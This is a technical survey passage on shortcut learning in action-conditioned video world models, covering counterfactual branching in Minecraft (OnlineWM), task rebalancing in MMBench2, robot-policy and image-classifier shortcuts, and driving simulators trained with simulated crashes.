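Clark and colleagues corrected their climate emulator by running a physics program with combinations of inputs that had never occurred. A video game can be used to correct a video-generating world model in the same way, because the game can show what any action does in any scene. *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Minecraft, a game set in a landscape of blocks, to retrain a model whose videos often didn't follow the user's commands.

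Their main example is the command to look up while walking, which HY-World 1.5, the model they started from, fails to follow. Tilting the view upwards isn't especially hard to render. They attribute the failure to training data in which players rarely looked up while walking. They give no counts, so I use made-up numbers to illustrate the shortcut. Suppose the player walks in 500 of 1,000 clips, looks up in 100, and does both in only 5. If the two actions were independent, 50 clips would contain both, so the PMI is log(5/50), or about −2.3. A model that ignores the command and keeps the view level whenever the player walks is then right in 99% of the walking clips.

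### Uneven use of the controls

*GameFactory* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forward key made up 50.11% of key presses in a set of recordings of human Minecraft play, and the backward key 0.32%. A model trained on these recordings moved forward when told to jump on the spot, and stood still when told to walk backwards.

Yu and colleagues then recorded 70 hours of scripted play in which each of the four direction keys made up 13.56% of presses. A model trained on this data carried out both commands. Its error in image motion was 43.48, compared with 107.67 for the model trained on human play. The test clips came from the scripted recordings, which favoured the model trained on them, so the other model's failure to carry out the two commands is better evidence of a shortcut than the difference in error.

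Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, trained a model on 10,000 hours of bots playing Rocket League, a football game with cars. The bots start nearly every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model sometimes makes a car boost at kickoff when the player hasn't pressed the key. In about 40 minutes of human play, the researchers counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded.

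But a missing combination doesn't always cause an error. The bots never all stopped at once, yet the model keeps the cars still when every player does nothing. This suggests that it has learned that a car needs a command to move, even though it sometimes breaks that rule at kickoff. (Predictions that ignore the action also occur in other control tasks.)

### Choosing which branches to record

OnlineWM combines nine movement commands, including standing still, with five view commands to make 45 actions. Eight of these, or 18%, combine moving with looking up, so that pair is common in random play if all 45 actions are equally likely. Some combinations of action and scene are still rare, such as walking into the leaves of a tree. Miao and colleagues use the model's errors to look for useful combinations.

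They run 32 Minecraft worlds in parallel. In each world, they try eight randomly chosen actions from the current state and record 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, of each. These are counterfactual branches, and the game supplies the true outcome of every one. They then mix each recording with the same random noise and measure how badly a slowly updated copy of the model predicts the way back to the clean video. If s(n, b) is the error for branch b in world n, they split it into

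d(n) = the average of s(n, b) over the eight branches

δ(n, b) = s(n, b) − d(n)

where d measures the difficulty of the scene and δ the difficulty of the action within that scene. Here is an invented example with two worlds and four actions:

| Action | Error in a desert | Action part | Error in a forest | Action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| Walk left | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.54 | −0.04 |
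| Look down | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Walk forward and look up | 0.30 | +0.13 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| Average (scene part) | 0.17 | | 0.58 | |

OnlineWM pairs hard scenes with easier actions and easy scenes with harder ones. In the forest it would choose walking forward, and in the desert it would choose walking forward while looking up. Ranking the branches by total error would put every forest branch above every desert branch, because leaves are hard to predict whatever the player does. OnlineWM picks a branch at random one time in five.

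The game continues from the chosen branch for another 128 frames, which become a training clip for the ordinary loss. The selection therefore probably works partly by deciding where the clips start. With 32 new clips every six steps, the 3,000 training steps use about 16,000 clips, or 28 hours of play.

Always choosing the branch with the largest error in each world made early training unstable. In a separate experiment, it gave an action accuracy of 0.404, compared with 0.486 for random branches. (These scores aren't comparable with the main results below, where random selection scored differently.)

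Miao and colleagues argue that a useful example has to be learnable as well as new. A quick turn, for instance, may reveal landscape that the earlier frames didn't show, and more training can't remove the error in predicting it. In the hardest scene, however, their compromise selects the hardest action only through its random picks, or 2.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% under random selection.

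The action part of the error therefore reflects both how poorly the model follows a command and how much unpredictable scenery the command reveals. *CAER* (2026) measures the action's influence more directly. It removes the true action from the model's input, keeps the history and noise the same, and uses the change in the prediction at each place in the video to reweight training. But this change is the model's estimate of the action's effect, so a command that already has little effect on the prediction might receive little weight.

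### Pushing the prediction away from a similar branch

Much of a video frame looks the same whichever action the player takes, so a model can predict most of it correctly without using the action. To emphasize what the action changes, Miao and colleagues pair the chosen branch with a negative example, the most similar-looking of the other seven branches. The negative example also really happened in the game, but under a different action.

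The loss is easier to follow if a single number stands for the whole video, say how far the view tilts upwards. In this example, the player walks and looks up in the true branch and only walks in the other:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| z₊ | the true branch | 1 |
| z₋ | the similar-looking branch | 0 |
| h | how similar the two branches look, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| ε | random noise | 0 |
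| σ | the share of noise in the mixture | 0.5 |
| λ | strength of the shift towards the wrong branch | 0.1 |
| α = h/2 | weight of the negative example | 0.4 |

The input to the model is a noisy version of the true branch, shifted slightly towards the wrong one:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z₊ + σε + λhσ(1 − σ)(z₋ − z₊) = 0.5 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.48

The shift makes the noisy picture a slightly worse guide, which gives the model more reason to use the action. The model also receives the starting state and the true action. It predicts a velocity v, the direction from the clean video to the noise, so z̃ − σv is its estimate of the clean video. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts v_old from the same input. The method then combines the two velocities:

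v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv, which gives the estimate ẑ₊ = z̃ − σv⁺

v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv, which gives the estimate ẑ₋ = z̃ − σv⁻

Miao and colleagues set β to 1. That makes ẑ₊ the current model's estimate, and ẑ₋ its mirror image on the other side of the old model's estimate. The loss is

L = (1 − α)‖ẑ₊ − z₊‖² + α‖ẑ₋ − z₋‖²

where each squared error is also divided by the average size of the error. With only one number, each term then equals the plain distance between estimate and target.

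Suppose both models start with an estimate of 0.3, a mostly level view. The loss is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If training raises the current estimate to 0.5, the mirror image falls to 0.1 and the loss drops to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Both terms fall because moving the mirror image towards the wrong branch moves the current estimate away from it.

The push doesn't carry the estimate past the true value. Once both models predict 1, moving to 1.1 would lower the loss by 0.04 through the negative term but raise it by 0.06 through the positive one. The weight α is never more than one half, so the pull is always at least as strong as the push. If two actions both leave the player stuck against a wall, the branches are identical and α is one half, so the pull and push cancel out harmlessly.

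The full training loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.2 times L. Its positive and negative velocities follow Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCompass*, whose trained version of HY-World 1.5 is also OnlineWM's starting point. Wang and colleagues generated several clips for the same command and scored them on picture quality and on whether the camera seemed to move as commanded. They then trained the model towards the better clips and away from the worse ones. That needs no simulator, but a clip in which the player walks straight through a tree could score well for following the command "forward". A branch recorded in the game shows the player stopping. (Some robot researchers similarly use real failed attempts as negative examples.)

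Negatives can be chosen by outcome as well as by visual similarity. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) requires the two branches to have different outcomes, and includes pairs that look alike but differ in something hidden. This avoids identical pairs, but it needs outcome labels.

### Better control, with some causes still mixed together

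Miao and colleagues tested the models on hand-picked difficult Minecraft scenes, with actions that changed more often than in training. They estimated the camera's path in each generated video and converted it back into commands. Combined accuracy is the share of steps at which both the movement and the view direction were right.

| Training | Combined accuracy | Average of movement and view accuracy | Rotation error (degrees) | Position error |
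|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.240 | 0.490 | 0.691 | 0.0235 |
| Random data | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.639 | 0.0199 |
| Random data and similar negatives | 0.369 | 0.596 | 0.502 | 0.0172 |
| Active selection | 0.393 | 0.610 | 0.503 | 0.0166 |
| Active selection and random negatives | 0.410 | 0.622 | 0.467 | 0.0163 |
| Active selection and similar negatives | 0.425 | 0.640 | 0.407 | 0.0159 |

The full method did best on every measure of control. Compared with random data, it reduced the rotation error by 36% and the position error by 20%. The model still got the whole command right at fewer than half of the steps, though errors in estimating the camera's path also lower this score.

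Training on random data produced the largest gain in accuracy, from 0.240 to 0.356. This gain is also the hardest to interpret, because the base model couldn't produce videos that looked like Minecraft. The model learned both the look of the game and its controls from the new data, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

Active selection and negatives seem to work better together. Adding similar negatives raised combined accuracy by 0.013 with random data and by 0.032 with active selection. About half of the 0.032 gain remained when the negative was a random branch. The paper reports only one result for each version and no spread between training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

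It is also unclear how much the push itself contributes, because adding the negatives also adds the chosen branch as a target, and no version kept the pull without the push. Another useful comparison would be a model trained on both branches in the ordinary way, each with its own action. This training would already penalise the model for ignoring the action, as in the pair of one success and one failure that Xu and colleagues analysed. The scene and action scores need a similar test, since Miao and colleagues compared their selection only with random branches. Taking a branch of medium difficulty in every world might work just as well.

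Adding negatives to active selection improved control but slightly worsened one measure of image similarity. SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast with the real video, fell from 0.538 to 0.531, the same score as for random data. LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's features, improved from 0.419 to 0.411 (lower is better).

In one test scene, for example, the player walks into the leaves of a tree, which block most of the view. The full model shows the collision correctly, but the version trained on random data shows the player taking the more common path under the tree.

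Some of this control carried over to scenes that looked nothing like Minecraft. Without further training, the model followed commands more accurately than the WorldCompass version in a set of example scenes, especially commands to look up. This suggests that the model learned more than how Minecraft looks when the view tilts. However, the published evidence is only a handful of scenes, and the view changed faster than in WorldCompass's usual tests, so OnlineWM's practice with quick turns may explain part of its advantage.

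### Paired battles in Multiverse Mechanica

OnlineWM teaches a model that different actions have different results. A model also has to learn what an action does not change. In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional battle game to study this. In the game, a warrior with a light weapon can carry a shield and use it to block attacks, and a successful block prevents damage.

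Each rule comes with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the shield rule, the main arrows run from weapon to shield, from shield to block, and from block to damage. The game can play the same battle twice from the same starting conditions and random seed, changing one variable directly. The graph shows what should stay the same in each pair. If the game removes the shield, blocking and damage may change, but the weapon and the background forest must not, because no arrows lead from the shield to them.

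As a first test, Ness and colleagues generated 1,000 of these contrasts and fine-tuned an image generator on single frames from the moment of impact. They added a loss with two parts:

L = λ₁‖ω̂₀ − ω̂₁‖² + λ₂ Σₜ‖ε₀(t) − ε₁(t)‖²

Running the generator backwards from the two images recovers the starting noise for each, ω̂₀ and ω̂₁. This noise represents everything that the change should not affect, so the first part of the loss penalises any difference between ω̂₀ and ω̂₁. ε₀(t) and ε₁(t) are the generator's noise predictions for the two images at step t. The second part makes these predictions agree at the noisiest steps, which determine the overall layout. The graphs helped determine which battles to pair but do not appear in the loss.

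The results are mixed. The difference between the recovered noises fell from 0.793 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.092 with both parts of the loss. But when the generator had to show the same battle with one variable changed, its images matched the game's real ones less closely (an SSIM of 0.196, compared with 0.358 for ordinary fine-tuning). It also reproduced the original images less accurately (0.429, down from 0.776), so the recovered noises may agree better partly because they contain less information about each image. In the published examples, a shield appears while most of the scene stays the same. But the similarity scores cover the whole image and don't test whether blocking with the shield prevents damage, so they are weak evidence that the generator learned that rule.

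*Twin Rollouts* (2026) proposes rewarding a video model for both showing an action's effects correctly and keeping the rest of the scene the same when the action changes. The method copies the simulator's state where the two action sequences diverge, then runs the simulator from that copy to get the true outcome of the alternative. The model generates both versions with the same random noise, so any difference in a part of the scene that the action can't affect counts as an error.

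All of these methods need a world that can be rerun from the same moment. OnlineWM needs a game that can branch and report the action and camera position. Multiverse Mechanica also needs control of the random seed and internal variables, and a causal graph of the game's rules. Ordinary video has none of this, since a camera records only one outcome of each moment.

More footage can't fully make up for the missing alternatives. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat pushed by a hidden current. It proves that a world model trained only on what happened cannot, on its own, determine where the boat would have gone under different steering in the same current, however much data it has. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, a simple correction gives a good approximation over short times:

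alternative outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the current, so the model only has to predict the difference between the effects of the two actions. On four simulators, this raised the share of variation explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. But the correction only works if the model already responds properly to actions. If the model ignores them, its two predictions are identical and the formula returns the observed outcome.

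## Rebalancing training data across 200 control tasks

OnlineWM improved its model with newly generated Minecraft clips. It takes fewer resources to keep the existing recordings and change how often the model trains on each one. Hansen and Wang (2026) tried this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a world model trained on 200 simulated control tasks, ranging from Atari games to robot arms. They argue that the model's errors come mainly from gaps in what the training data covers. They found that balancing the tasks helps, but did not show that it removes a shortcut within any one task.

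### The dataset and the model

Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, contains 65,600 recorded episodes of 210 tasks, or 427 hours of video. The recordings include the true actions and rewards, and every task comes with a working simulator for collecting more data. They trained on 200 tasks and kept the other 10 for later tests.

Experts tend to do the same things in the same situations, so the dataset also includes random actions, periods of doing nothing and human play using a keyboard. In some recordings, the expert's actions are reversed, repeated, weakened or dropped. The behaviour often changes partway through an episode, which reduces the correlation between situations and actions.

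The model has 350 million parameters and follows a 2025 design called Dreamer 4. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a code and can turn the code back into an image. A dynamics model then predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. These large steps are the "shortcut" in the name of its training objective, "shortcut flow matching", which is unrelated to shortcut learning.

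### Misread scenes, ignored actions and diverging rollouts

Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what the environment would do. They link three kinds of failure to different stages of the model.

When a world model represents a scene incorrectly, the error occurs in the tokenizer, before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, the tokenizer might put the agent and the goal in the right places but replace the walls with those of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then predicts what would happen in the wrong maze.

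When the model ignores actions, its predictions barely change with the user's input. To test for this, Hansen and Wang randomly swap the actions between clips, leave the frames unchanged and measure the error in predicting one step ahead:

action-shuffle ratio = error with swapped actions / error with the recorded actions

A ratio of 1 means the actions make no difference, and Hansen and Wang count a model as ignoring them if its ratio is below 1.1. But the ratio can rise without the action mattering more. Suppose the error is 0.10 with the right action and 0.15 with the wrong one, for a ratio of 1.5. If the model gets better at drawing the background and both errors fall by 0.05, the ratio rises to 2, although the difference between the errors is still 0.05.

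In a diverging rollout, the model starts to predict impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. To detect divergence, Hansen and Wang compare each rollout with a video that repeats the last real frame. They score both by PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels (dB), and call the rollout divergent if it scores no better than the repeated frame.

### Three warning signals

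The simulator can reveal these errors afterwards, but a planner needs a warning before it acts. Hansen and Wang calculate three signals from the model itself, without labels or extra training:

- The re-encoding error is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, where ẑ is the predicted code. The tokenizer turns the code into an image and back again. If the image contains something the tokenizer can't represent well, the code comes back changed.
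- Denoising instability measures how much the model's estimate of the finished frame still changes in the second half of the denoising steps.
- Seed disagreement is the variance between predictions that start from different random noise but use the same past frames and action.

All three signals tend to be larger when a lot is moving, even if the model is doing well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. In an invented example, a fast game has a signal of 0.6 and an m of 1.2, while a slow robot arm has a signal of 0.3 and an m of 0.2. The raw signals make the game look worse, but after division the game scores 0.5 and the arm 1.5.

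On about 9,000 held-out clips, the divided signals had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The next table shows how well various measures separate tasks with a failure from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Ignored actions | Diverging rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Denoising instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
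| Seed disagreement, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Denoising instability, undivided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone predicts diverging rollouts almost as well as the three signals do. This is probably partly due to how divergence is defined, because when a scene hardly moves, a frozen frame is nearly correct and even a good model may fail to beat it. Dividing by a small m also makes the signals larger in these scenes. The signals have a larger advantage in predicting ignored actions, where they score 0.87 to 0.89 and motion alone scores 0.80.

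The number of frames barely predicts which tasks fail, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain the failures. This doesn't refute Hansen and Wang, whose claim is about combinations of state and action. A swinging pendulum looks much the same in every episode, while the Atari game Krull varies greatly, so the same number of frames covers much more of the pendulum task than of Krull. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly defines the coverage gap by the consequences of actions, not by visual variety or dataset size. Maps of four tasks support the claim better, because re-encoding error was highest in places that rarely appeared in the recordings.

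### Sampling by task instead of by frame

Each of the 200 training tasks has 260 episodes, but an episode lasts anywhere from 25 frames in some robot tasks to 1,000 in Atari games. The shortest tasks therefore have 6,500 frames each and the longest have 260,000. If training picks frames at random from all 20 million, it favours the longest tasks 40 to 1. Hansen and Wang instead gave every task an equal chance:

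| Episode length | Frames per task | Share when sampling by frame | Share when sampling by task | Change in how often each frame appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6,500 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 15 times as often |
| 250 | 65,000 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 1.5 times as often |
| 1,000 | 260,000 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4 times as often |

They started from a model trained by frame, then trained the tokenizer and the dynamics model for another 30,000 steps each. They tried sampling by task for the tokenizer only, for the dynamics model only, and for both. The changes from the original model, averaged over held-out recordings from all 200 tasks, were:

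| Part trained by task | Rollout quality (dB) | Accuracy of re-encoded frames (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | +0.42 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Dynamics model only | +0.68 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| Both | +0.88 | +0.44 | +0.29 |

The gain of 0.88 dB in rollout quality corresponds to about 18% less squared pixel error. All three warning signals also fell.

Extra training alone doesn't explain these gains. Another 30,000 steps of sampling by frame barely changed the tokenizer (−0.01 dB) and raised the dynamics model's action-shuffle ratio by only 0.02. But the averages weight each task about equally, and sampling by task is designed to improve averages of that kind. They could hide losses in the long Atari games, whose frames now appear less often.

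Hansen and Wang also tried changing the loss weights and report, without figures, that changing the sampling worked better. The two methods can produce the same average update, but the dynamics model trains on batches of 512 clips, and sampling by frame would include a given 25-frame task in only about one batch in six. Its clips would then need a weight of 15, causing a sudden large update whenever one appeared. Sampling by task includes two or three of its clips in a typical batch. Inverse-probability weighting had a similar problem in the hidden-animal example, where the result depended on a few heavily weighted encounters.

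Neither method adds new recordings. Over 30,000 steps, sampling by task draws about 295 clips from each 25-frame episode, compared with 19 when sampling by frame. Each clip is 24 frames long, so clips from the same episode are nearly identical. The model could memorise them, but the improvement on held-out recordings suggests that memorisation wasn't a serious problem on average.

### Fifty trajectories from a new task

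Balancing can't add scenes that are missing from the training data. On the 10 tasks kept out of training, the tokenizer's accuracy was 17.3 dB before balancing and 17.1 dB afterwards. A ready-made tokenizer from the video generator Wan 2.1, which was trained on far more varied video, reached 36.6 dB.

Hansen and Wang therefore collected new data, comparing several ways of choosing actions with 50 trajectories per task for each. One method used the re-encoding error as a guide. The model imagined several sequences of actions, and the simulator carried out the one with the highest predicted error. They call this curiosity. After further training on each set, they used the model to plan and scored its performance from 0 to 1:

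| New data | Accuracy of re-encoded frames (dB) | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Random actions, chosen without a model, scored 0.118. Curiosity data scored within about 10% of the expert and human data, and collecting it didn't require anyone who could already do the task. The combined set scored highest, but it contained more than 50 trajectories per task. Each planning score is based on only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

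Adding recordings in which the agent does nothing doubled the tokenizer's accuracy, but planning was worse than with no new data. These recordings can show the model what a new task looks like, but not what any action does there. The action-shuffle ratio still rose from 1.29 to 1.55, perhaps because knowledge about actions in other tasks carried over, or because the other errors shrank.

The planning scores depend on both the world model and a policy trained to imitate recorded actions, because the planner starts its search from the actions this policy proposes. This may explain how the planner scored 0.276 on new tasks even though the world model's rollouts were 12.5 dB worse than a frozen frame. If the new data also changed the policy, recordings of doing nothing would have trained it to propose doing nothing.

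### Correlations inside a task

Sampling by task changes how often each task appears, but leaves the proportions inside it alone. If k is the task, s the state and a the action, then

p_balanced(s, a | k) = p_original(s, a | k)

For the robot with 100 successful grasps and 5 failures, showing its recordings 15 times as often is like collecting more of the same data, and ignoring the action still adds only 0.19 nats per example. (Counting only the failures more often would change this, and some robot researchers do so.)

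Balancing can still help indirectly. It makes the grasping task a larger part of the total loss, so a model that had fit the task poorly now reduces its loss more by learning what the actions do. This could account for some of the rise in the action-shuffle ratio.

However, training on the Push-T recordings more often wouldn't change the expert's habit of heading for a distant block, which Nam and colleagues linked to weaker responses to actions. Recordings from other policies could break that pattern, but Nam and colleagues note it is hard to tell whether a mixture covers enough combinations.

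Hansen and Wang (2026) released the models from before and after balancing in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, so researchers could test directly whether balancing removes shortcuts inside tasks. They could compare how strongly each model responds to actions in states where the recorded action is predictable and in states where it varies. If balancing removes these shortcuts, most of the improvement should be in the predictable states.

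Covering every combination may also be unnecessary. Nam and colleagues point out that a model can predict an unfamiliar combination if each part of the outcome depends on only a few inputs, and the model has seen those inputs together in training. For instance, 10 agent positions, 10 block positions and 8 actions make 800 combinations. If the agent is moving freely, its next position doesn't depend on the block, so the 80 combinations of agent position and action are enough to predict it. But the model has to learn that the block is irrelevant, which is difficult if the recorded action always depends on the block.

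The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Hansen and Wang's. Poor coverage explains many of the failures in MMBench2, and better coverage can correct them, but world models can fail for other reasons. In the hidden-animal example, the recordings included both actions with both kinds of animal, yet the model learned the wrong reward because it couldn't see the animal. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues corrected a climate emulator's response to CO2 by changing its network but not its training data. *Towards Safe World Models* assigns separate categories to errors that persist despite adequate coverage.

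The warning signals may also miss a shortcut, because a model that always predicts a successful grasp can generate a clear image of it, settle on it quickly and produce the same result from every random seed. The signals were fairly good at identifying tasks where the model ignored actions, but the published scores compare whole tasks, not moments within a task.

A separate detector has a similar weakness. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on real transitions to check whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. It separated accurate from inaccurate predictions with a score of 0.80 in one navigation environment and 0.69 in another, on the same scale as the table of warning signals. But it doesn't use the action, so it can't detect when a prediction shows a possible outcome of the wrong action. A second detector, designed to check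 whether the action matched the outcome, scored 0.49, no better than chance.

### Shortcuts in robot policies and image classifiers

Research on other kinds of model shows more directly how a correlation can survive balancing. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies that choose a robot's actions from images and written instructions. Many such policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to record its own tasks with its own cameras and backgrounds, so a policy can often guess the task from the scene. In one test, three policies told to put a spoon on a towel all tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets.

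Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly task and viewpoint depend on each other when two sub-datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common. Their formula assumes that the sub-datasets have equal weight, so equal weighting evidently doesn't remove the dependence, and it can even strengthen it. If task and viewpoint are independent within each of these sub-datasets, their mutual information across both equals the uncertainty about which sub-dataset an example comes from. That uncertainty is 0.17 bits if one sub-dataset is 40 times as large as the other, and 1 bit if they have equal weight.

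Adding new combinations of object and viewpoint worked better. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0 on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time, and people scored its shortcut-following at 0.6. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%, even though the original objects still had only one viewpoint each in training.

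Adding variety to training data can make shortcut learning worse if the variety still co-occurs with the task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own set of viewpoints, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Correcting one correlation can also make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated this with image classifiers in 2023. They made pictures of city cars and country cars in which 95% had a matching background and 95% had a matching object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They then resampled the training images to balance the background, the object or both:

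| What the resampling balanced | Accuracy on the usual mix | Change with unusual background | Change with unusual object | Change with both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, relative to accuracy on the usual mix. Balancing the object removed the object shortcut but almost quadrupled the drop in accuracy with an unusual background. The background still matched the car 95% of the time, so it remained a useful clue. Balancing both object and background reduced both shortcuts but also greatly reduced accuracy on the usual mix.

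Hansen and Wang saw no such trade-off among the three failures they studied, which all became less common on average. But they balanced the data only by task, and their averages wouldn't show whether the model had come to rely more on some correlation within a task. Repeating the classifier experiment with a world model would require labels for at least two such correlations.

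## Driving simulators trained on careful drivers

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, because drivers brake, yield and keep to their lanes. Balancing a dataset can't add events that nobody recorded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that even the risky moments in recordings nearly always end safely. A world model can then learn that risky moments end safely whatever the car does.

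For example, in one real accident, a car ran into a slower one ahead without braking. Vista, a driving world model, received an image from just before the crash and the path the rear car took. In its video, the lead car kept pace with the rear car, so the gap never closed. Another model, GEM, made the lead car accelerate away. In a different accident, a van crossed in front of the car with the camera. Vista made the van vanish, while GEM stopped the camera car, although the supplied path led into the collision.

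The same test covered 100 real accidents. Half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of them and GEM in 12%. Both models' most common error was to make the car leave the path supplied as its action.

A model retrained on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident videos generated the collision in 86% of cases. To check whether it had just learned to generate collisions from any footage that looked like the accident videos, the researchers also tested it on 50 safe clips from the same collection, and it generated a collision in 8% of them. This counts against a shortcut based only on how the footage looks. But the safe clips came from early in each video, before anything unusual happened. A model that predicted a crash whenever another vehicle was very close might also pass this test, so near misses would be a harder one.

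### Adding bad driving from a simulator

Accident videos show what a crash looks like, but they rarely include an exact record of the driver's actions, and nobody can choose those actions in advance. A simulator solves both problems. Yang, Chitta and colleagues, in *ReSim*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combined real driving with deliberately bad driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. (Robot researchers simulate failed grasps for similar reasons.)

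ReSim's training data came from three sources:

| Source | Clips | Actions recorded? | Kind of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDV, online driving videos | 4 million | no | ordinary |
| NAVSIM, a research dataset | 85,000 | yes | careful |
| CARLA | 88,000 | yes | about half careful, half hazardous |

The hazardous clips make up only about 1% of the total, but a quarter of the clips with recorded actions. In each one, a competent driving program controls the car for a second, then the car performs a randomly chosen manoeuvre for four seconds. It might turn off its course, force its way into another lane, or, with its brakes disabled, accelerate towards the vehicle ahead.

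This design reduces the problem that an expert's actions carry hidden information. The model sees 0.9 seconds of video before it starts to predict, which is about as long as the competent program drives. The opening frames therefore give little indication of whether the car is about to swerve, so the model has to use the action to predict what follows.

ReSim starts from the video generator CogVideoX and trains in three stages. The first stage uses only the online videos, which show how traffic looks and moves. The second stage mixes all three sources and teaches the model to follow a path, given as a series of future positions. Most of the network stays fixed at this stage, and the images are small to save computation. The last stage trains the whole network on the same sources at full resolution.

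Yang and colleagues also changed the loss. Besides comparing each predicted frame with the real one, they compare the changes between frames:

L = L_diffusion + 0.1 × L_dynamics

L_dynamics is large when the predicted movement is wrong, even if each frame looks plausible. Training also uses very noisy videos more often, because a model can restore a slightly noisy frame by averaging the neighbouring frames, without learning how anything moves.

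### Results with and without the simulated clips

The next table compares ReSim with Vista and a version of ReSim trained without CARLA. The last column gives the score for real video in the first two rows and for a perfect choice in the third.

| Test | Vista | ReSim without CARLA | ReSim with CARLA | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, given the real driver's path (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
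| Path error, given no path (lower is better) | 5.68 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| Driving score when choosing between two policies (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 |

The first two rows use 540 recorded Waymo scenes that were not in the training data. A separate network estimates the car's path from each generated video. Its estimates are imprecise, so even real video has an error of 0.58. The simulated clips reduced the error by about a quarter, but these tests involve only careful driving.

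For the third row, the team picked 300 difficult scenes in which one of two driving policies fails and the other succeeds. ReSim generates a video of each policy's proposed path. A second network, trained on CARLA's records of collisions and other violations, then scores the videos. Averaging the two policies gives 66.8. ReSim improves on that by 2.9 points without the simulated clips and by 7.3 with them.

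In a direct test of hazardous actions, 15 people compared videos from the three models and gave 600 answers in all. ReSim with CARLA received the most votes for both realism and following the requested path. The questions didn't cover whether the consequences of the actions were right, so a video could win votes for following a path towards a parked van even if the van disappeared.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the hazardous driving. Removing CARLA takes out about half of the clips with recorded actions, including about 44,000 clips of careful driving. A version trained on 88,000 careful CARLA clips would separate the effect of hazardous driving from the effect of having more clips with recorded actions.

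### Could the model link simulated graphics with crashes?

Every deliberately hazardous clip comes from CARLA, so the mixture creates a new correlation between CARLA and hazardous driving. If the real clips contain no hazardous driving, the PMI between the two is about 0.68 among the clips with recorded actions. The model could learn to predict dangerous outcomes in scenes that look simulated and keep predicting safe ones in scenes that look real. The second error is more serious because users care about the scenes that look real.

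Two features of the training make it harder for the model to link CARLA's graphics with trouble. About half of the CARLA clips show careful driving, so the model can't predict the outcome from the graphics alone. The model also always receives the car's path for CARLA clips, whereas the team hides it for half of the NAVSIM examples. Without the path, the model would have to guess from the scene whether a simulated car was about to swerve, and Yang and colleagues say this guessing could also interfere with what it learns about careful driving.

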